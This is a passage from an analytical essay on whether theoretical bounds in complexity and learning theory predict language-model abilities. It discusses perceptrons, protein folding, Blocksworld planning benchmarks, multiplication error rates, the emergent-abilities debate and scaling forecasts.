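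This is a sound argument against a ceiling built into the training task, because training rewards better prediction however good the model already is, even beyond human level. When critics objected, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to deny such a ceiling. But *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also claims that predicting text is a harder task than being a person, and two readers disputed this in the comments. Jan Kulveit argued that human brains predict what the senses will report, which is also a task with no upper limit. He added that knowing some predictions are very hard doesn't show which ones a model will learn to make.

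Paul Christiano gave the example of a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with the widely used RSA method. Perfect play requires breaking RSA. If we train a program on this game and it wins a third of the time, it has done no better than guessing, and we can't infer anything about what it learned from the difficulty of perfect play. Christiano also expects models to change the world well before they approach perfect prediction, partly because they can copy the useful reasoning steps that people write down.

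Even if a model could learn to break hash functions, doing so would barely reduce its training error. Suppose an unpredictable 256-bit answer appears once in every ten million tokens of training text. Predicting these answers perfectly would reduce the average error by about 0.000026 bits per token. Reducing the error on every ordinary token by a thousandth of a bit would help about 40 times as much.

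Finzi and colleagues divide the information in data into structure, which a learner with limited computing time can store as a program, and noise, which it can't predict. One of their examples is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. A learner with unlimited computing time could describe a million-bit string by giving the generator and a seed of, say, 128 bits. By their theorem, a learner restricted to polynomial time finds almost a million bits of noise and practically nothing to learn. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe. If they do, adding their output to the training text won't teach a model to break them.

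Real lists of hashes also contain many easy cases. If the original text is a password of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a computer that hashes a billion of them a second can try them all within four minutes. A model could also memorise the hashes of common passwords. Reversing the function is infeasible only when the original text is long and random enough.

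A commenter on Yudkowsky's post says they made a similar case in a forum essay, *The Limit of Language Models*. The essay argues that a perfect predictor of everything people have written would need to model the world they wrote about, but it concedes that a real model's data and design may keep it far short of perfect prediction. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that besides training models to predict text, developers use fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and feedback from people.

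The ideal of perfect prediction gives no reason to expect that abilities will stop at human level or that any particular ability will appear. Training is most likely to produce abilities that often improve prediction and that a model can learn a little at a time. Reversing a secure hash function would rarely improve prediction, and a model can't learn to do it gradually.

### What would settle a disputed case

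One way to settle whether a bound limits a useful ability is to prove that the inputs that arise in practice are hard. Some results in cryptography come close to this. One concerns a large prime number *p* and a number *g* whose powers leave every possible remainder except zero when divided by *p*. Someone picks a secret exponent *x* and publishes *h*, the remainder when *g^x* is divided by *p*. The task is to find *x* from *p*, *g* and *h*.

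Suppose a fast method works for only 1% of the possible values of *h*. Given any *h*, we can multiply it by *g^r* for a random *r* and take the remainder. The result is a random value whose exponent is either *x* + *r* or *p* − 1 less than that. The method has a 1% chance of finding this exponent, and if it does, we can work out *x* and check it. If we try 460 times with a new random *r* each time, the chance that every try fails is below 1%. A fast method for 1% of values would therefore give a fast method for all of them, so if no fast method works for every *h*, none works for even 1% of them.

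Even this result is conditional, because nobody has proved that the task is hard for any *h*, and a large quantum computer could do it quickly. The result also depends on being able to turn any case into a random one. Nobody knows how to do that for flight schedules, real programs or conversation, so a proof that their typical cases are hard would need a different method.

The other way is to build a system that handles the inputs people have. Fluri and colleagues retest each attack with new secret keys, so a model can't pass by memorising an answer. When the task is to tell which of two things a scheme has encrypted, the attack must win at least 17 of 20 games, which a random guesser would do about 0.1% of the time. Failures are harder to interpret, because the models often identified the right attack but ran out of time before they could turn it into working code. Some of the schemes they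 didn't break may have no practical attack, and we couldn't learn which ones from further failures.

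## What earlier bounds predicted and which abilities appeared

We can now check some past arguments from limits of computation against what happened. In several well-known cases, people concluded from a theorem, or from a run of failures, that a certain kind of machine would never do something. If the ability appeared anyway, the theorem still holds, but some other premise was false. For example, people may have wanted a different task from the one in the theorem, or engineers may have built a different kind of system.

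### A single threshold unit

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of an early kind of neural network. The simplest perceptron is a single threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. No such unit can tell whether two bits differ. To do so, it would need weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that meet three conditions:

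1. 0 ≤ *t*, so that the output is 0 when both bits are 0.
2. *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*, so that the output is 1 when only one bit is 1.
3. *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*, so that the output is 0 when both bits are 1.

The second condition makes *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* isn't negative. This contradicts the third condition.

The proof is still valid, and no amount of training data gets around it. But the wider conclusion that neural networks in general had little future was wrong. Minsky and Papert suspected that extra layers wouldn't help much, though they presented this as an intuition. Three units in two layers can tell whether two bits differ. One checks whether at least one bit is 1, another checks whether both are, and the third outputs 1 if the first does and the second doesn't. Researchers stopped relying on the kind of system the bound covered. By the late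 1980s they were training networks with several layers by gradient descent, and the transformer is a later design of that kind.

### The shapes of proteins

In the passage that Gwern quotes, Naam says only that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult, and he uses them as a comparison for how hard it might be to increase intelligence. Gwern mentions the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 next to this passage, which suggests that events proved Naam wrong. But Naam doesn't say there that computers will never predict how proteins fold.

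In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. Complexity theory could have suggested that this was out of reach, because finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models. But that result covers every possible chain, while biologists mostly want the shapes of proteins that living things make. Many of those fold by themselves within seconds, so they must be among the easier cases unless physical processes can solve NP-hard problems quickly. AlphaFold 2 also learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured, so it didn't have to search for the lowest energy from scratch.

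### Plans for stacking blocks

Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues used, is a standard test of planning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) reports that his group's tests of GPT-3 on such problems contradicted popular claims about its abilities. He calls language models essentially "n-gram models on steroids", and when GPT-4 did modestly better, he asked whether it was searching for plans or only getting better at retrieving ones that roughly matched.

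A sample in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) shows why someone might suspect retrieval. The prompt gives GPT-3 a solved problem and a new one. The solved problem's plan is to unstack one block, put it down, pick up another and stack it somewhere else. GPT-3's answer to the new problem is correct, but it uses the same four actions in the same order with different colours.

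In 2024, Kambhampati and others argued that language models cannot produce correct plans on their own because they have no internal model of the world, according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026).

No complexity result supported this conclusion. Finding the shortest plan for a Blocksworld problem is NP-hard, but many planning tests accept any plan that works. We can solve any Blocksworld problem by putting the blocks on the table one by one and then building the required stacks, which takes at most four actions per block. If we move only the blocks that are out of place or above one that is, each moves at most twice. Any plan must move each of them at least once, so ours has at most twice as many moves as the shortest. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), a study of planning prompts, cites a 1996 paper on finding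 near-optimal plans in time proportional to the size of the problem.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated new tasks in Blocksworld and seven other planning domains, with up to 477 blocks in the Blocksworld tasks. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. Kambhampati had proposed testing for retrieval by renaming the actions and objects so that familiar words no longer help. The researchers also ran this test, replacing every name with a random string. An update of the paper added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

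| Tasks solved | Blocksworld (of 45) | Blocksworld, renamed | All eight domains (of 360) | All eight, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

The sceptics were right about the models of their time, since GPT-3.5 solved nothing, but wrong to extend this to language models in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains despite the new names, so it may have drawn on similar tasks from its training. In those four domains, it solved 97 renamed tasks and 104 originals. But it never recognised the other four domains, and there it solved 134 renamed tasks and 141 originals.

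Scale alone may not explain the change. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large gain probably comes from training aimed at reasoning problems. The models also use far more computing power than conventional planners, which solve many of the tasks within seconds on a single processor core. In Rovers, a domain about planning the work of exploration vehicles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks, while the best planner solved 34.

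The easier tests are now largely uninformative. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help from a planner, averaged about 97% on four sets of PlanBench tasks, including a disguised version of Blocksworld. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks.

Finding the shortest plan is the version of the task that is hard in complexity theory. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on it. In most of their problems, each tower holds at most one block that the goal requires. The length of the shortest plan then follows a simple formula: two actions to clear away each block above a required one, plus two to stack each required block after the first. If four required blocks are each under three others, the shortest plan has 24 + 6 = 30 actions.

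The researchers say that the model matched the shortest length even with more than 100 required blocks. But they also report that it found a shortest plan for only 21% of the problems in this series, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of near-perfect precision. When each tower held two required blocks, it found a shortest plan for 10% of the problems, though it still found a working plan about 58% of the time, as before. The researchers had a formula for the shortest length in those problems too, so this drop isn't a sign of NP-hardness.

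### Long multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, supported a similar conclusion with experiments and a theorem. They tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55% of the time, and GPT-4 59%. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

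Their theorem concerns a task in which each step uses the result of the one before. Suppose ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and *c* is at most the chance that a wrong result becomes right again at the next step. If *s_n* is the probability of being right after *n* steps, then

*s_n* ≤ (1 − ε − *c*)*s*_(*n*−1) + *c*

For long tasks, this bound on the success rate approaches *c*/(*c* + ε). With ε = 1% and *c* = 0.1%, that is about 9%. Dziri and colleagues argue that *c* is usually tiny because a wrong number rarely leads to the right answer by chance. They infer that transformers may be inherently limited at complex tasks like these.

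But Dziri and colleagues also note that transformers can express all the tasks they tested, and that the theorem applies to any solver that is good but imperfect at single steps. It therefore applies to a person with pen and paper, who can still do long multiplication because checking the work makes *c* larger. The theorem does not determine ε or *c* for future models. If ε stayed at 1% and *c* were 10%, the limit would rise to 91%, however long the task is.

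Error rates have fallen. GPT-5's result in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test suggests about one error in 3,000 steps. If multiplying two three-digit numbers takes about 30 small steps, GPT-4's 59% accuracy corresponds to one error in 57 steps, while one error in 3,000 would give 99% accuracy. The comparison is rough because adding to a total isn't multiplication, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on assuming a fixed error rate.

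### Bounds that held

These cases give a biased picture, because failed predictions get more attention than bounds that hold. A fair count of successes would include bounds like the one on lossless compression. No program can shorten every file without losing information, because there are 2^*n* files of *n* bits and only 2^*n* − 1 shorter ones. It would also include the facts that a single threshold unit still can't tell whether two bits are equal and that n-gram models never learned to add arbitrarily long numbers.

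The bounds that held apply to a specific task and a specific system. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the difficulty of the task. This helps predict which models will gain the ability, since those with too few layers never will. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with *l* successive steps might need about *l* layers, but tasks such as tracking shuffled balls need fewer, because a transformer can combine the steps in pairs. Such a bound gives only the smallest number of layers at which an ability could appear, not whether training will produce it.

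### Abilities that appeared as models grew

Developers might instead hope to predict a large model's abilities from the results of smaller ones. Wei and colleagues collected published results from several families of models, ranging from 2 million to 540 billion parameters. They plotted each score against the computation used in training, and called an ability emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some model size and then rose well above chance.

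One of their examples is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, though no theorem had ruled this ability out. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training task might be the cause, and proposed a design that reads text in both directions. But scaling succeeded without that change. Google's PaLM later beat chance using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

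Two of the researchers hand-sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large task collection, and found no clear trend in which kinds were emergent. Arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples of emergence, but a relatively low share of arithmetic tasks were emergent. Eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks showed no progress at any model size, which was easier to explain because these models were built for text.

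The size at which an ability appeared wasn't fixed either. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, had not. At first, training models to follow written instructions seemed to work only with 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. A prediction based on size alone would have been wrong in both cases.

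### How strict marking can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. The same arithmetic can make a steady error rate look like a sudden collapse on longer puzzles. The table applies it to a 50-step task where mistakes are independent and a model gets credit only if every step is right.

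| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% therefore lifts the success rate from almost zero to 60%, but someone who counted mistakes would see steady progress. A small test can also hide the early part of the rise. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

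Three-digit addition shows the same effect. Krakauer and colleagues give scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If an answer has four digits and the model gets each one right independently, these scores correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% accuracy per digit. Accuracy per digit then rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling of size between the first two models and by about 11 between the last two, so it improves more slowly over the range where the score appears to jump.

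Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two arithmetic tasks with four GPT models of different sizes. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they made the tests larger, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

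The reply doesn't explain every case. Wei and colleagues had already tried scoring rules with partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option. On a four-option test with answers spread evenly, a model that always gives option A 100% scores 1.5 on average, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, but neither model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Smooth improvement on this measure therefore need not mean that a model is learning the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

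Schaeffer drew a reassuring conclusion about AGI in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023): "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the mathematics but not this conclusion. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, he compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are similar, because one wrong step in a long argument can ruin everything after it.

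Barak adds that we often don't know how to divide a task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it, and without those parts we can't measure accuracy per step. In his own work on hidden parities, for example, the network's weights on the secret positions grow gradually before the error falls abruptly, but an observer can follow that progress only by knowing which positions are secret. So even if every ability has a smooth measure, such measures may be of little use for predicting a new ability.

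### Forecasting a single ability

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims about scaling. The weak claim is that a model's prediction error falls as a power law when training computation increases. They cite studies in which the exponent lies between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times as much computation reduces the error by 15% to 55%. Measurements could refute this claim. The strong claim is that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this claim unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, and they recommend that researchers register their predictions before running tests.

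Their criticism applies equally to sceptics who say that models will never "really" reason but don't name a test for it. Kambhampati's renamed planning problems were a better challenge because a model could pass or fail them.

Tying each ability to a level of prediction error would make the strong claim more exact. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding that abilities emerge when this error reaches a tipping point, and that smooth scoring doesn't remove the tipping point. If the finding is right, a developer who knows the tipping point for an ability can estimate when another model will gain it. But developers can find the tipping point only after some model has passed it, so this method doesn't help predict an ability that no model has yet.

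Researchers can make more exact forecasts when they fully specify both the task and the training. For example, the curve Merrill and Sabharwal fitted for tracking shuffled balls implies that a model needs about 32 layers to track 1,000 shuffles. The forecast doesn't apply to general-purpose models, since the one Lee tested had enough layers but usually failed at two shuffles without writing out steps.

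In May 2026, Stanford HAI reported on a method that greatly reduces the computation needed to predict from smaller models how the largest models will scale. The method uses statistics from measurement science and education. Such forecasts still require tests where smaller models make measurable progress.

That progress can come quickly, as it did in mathematics. In 2022 Wei and colleagues cited challenging mathematics as a task on which even the largest models did no better than chance. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

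The first score is for the original 50 problems, and the second is for a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and the 2025 model had solved every faulty problem but been marked wrong, its score would still have been below 50%.

No known bound on transformers or on learning had predicted or ruled out this rise. The hardness results for proving theorems cover all statements, including some whose shortest proofs are too long for anyone to write down. A test like FrontierMath can include only problems whose answers its authors know, so someone could already solve each one.
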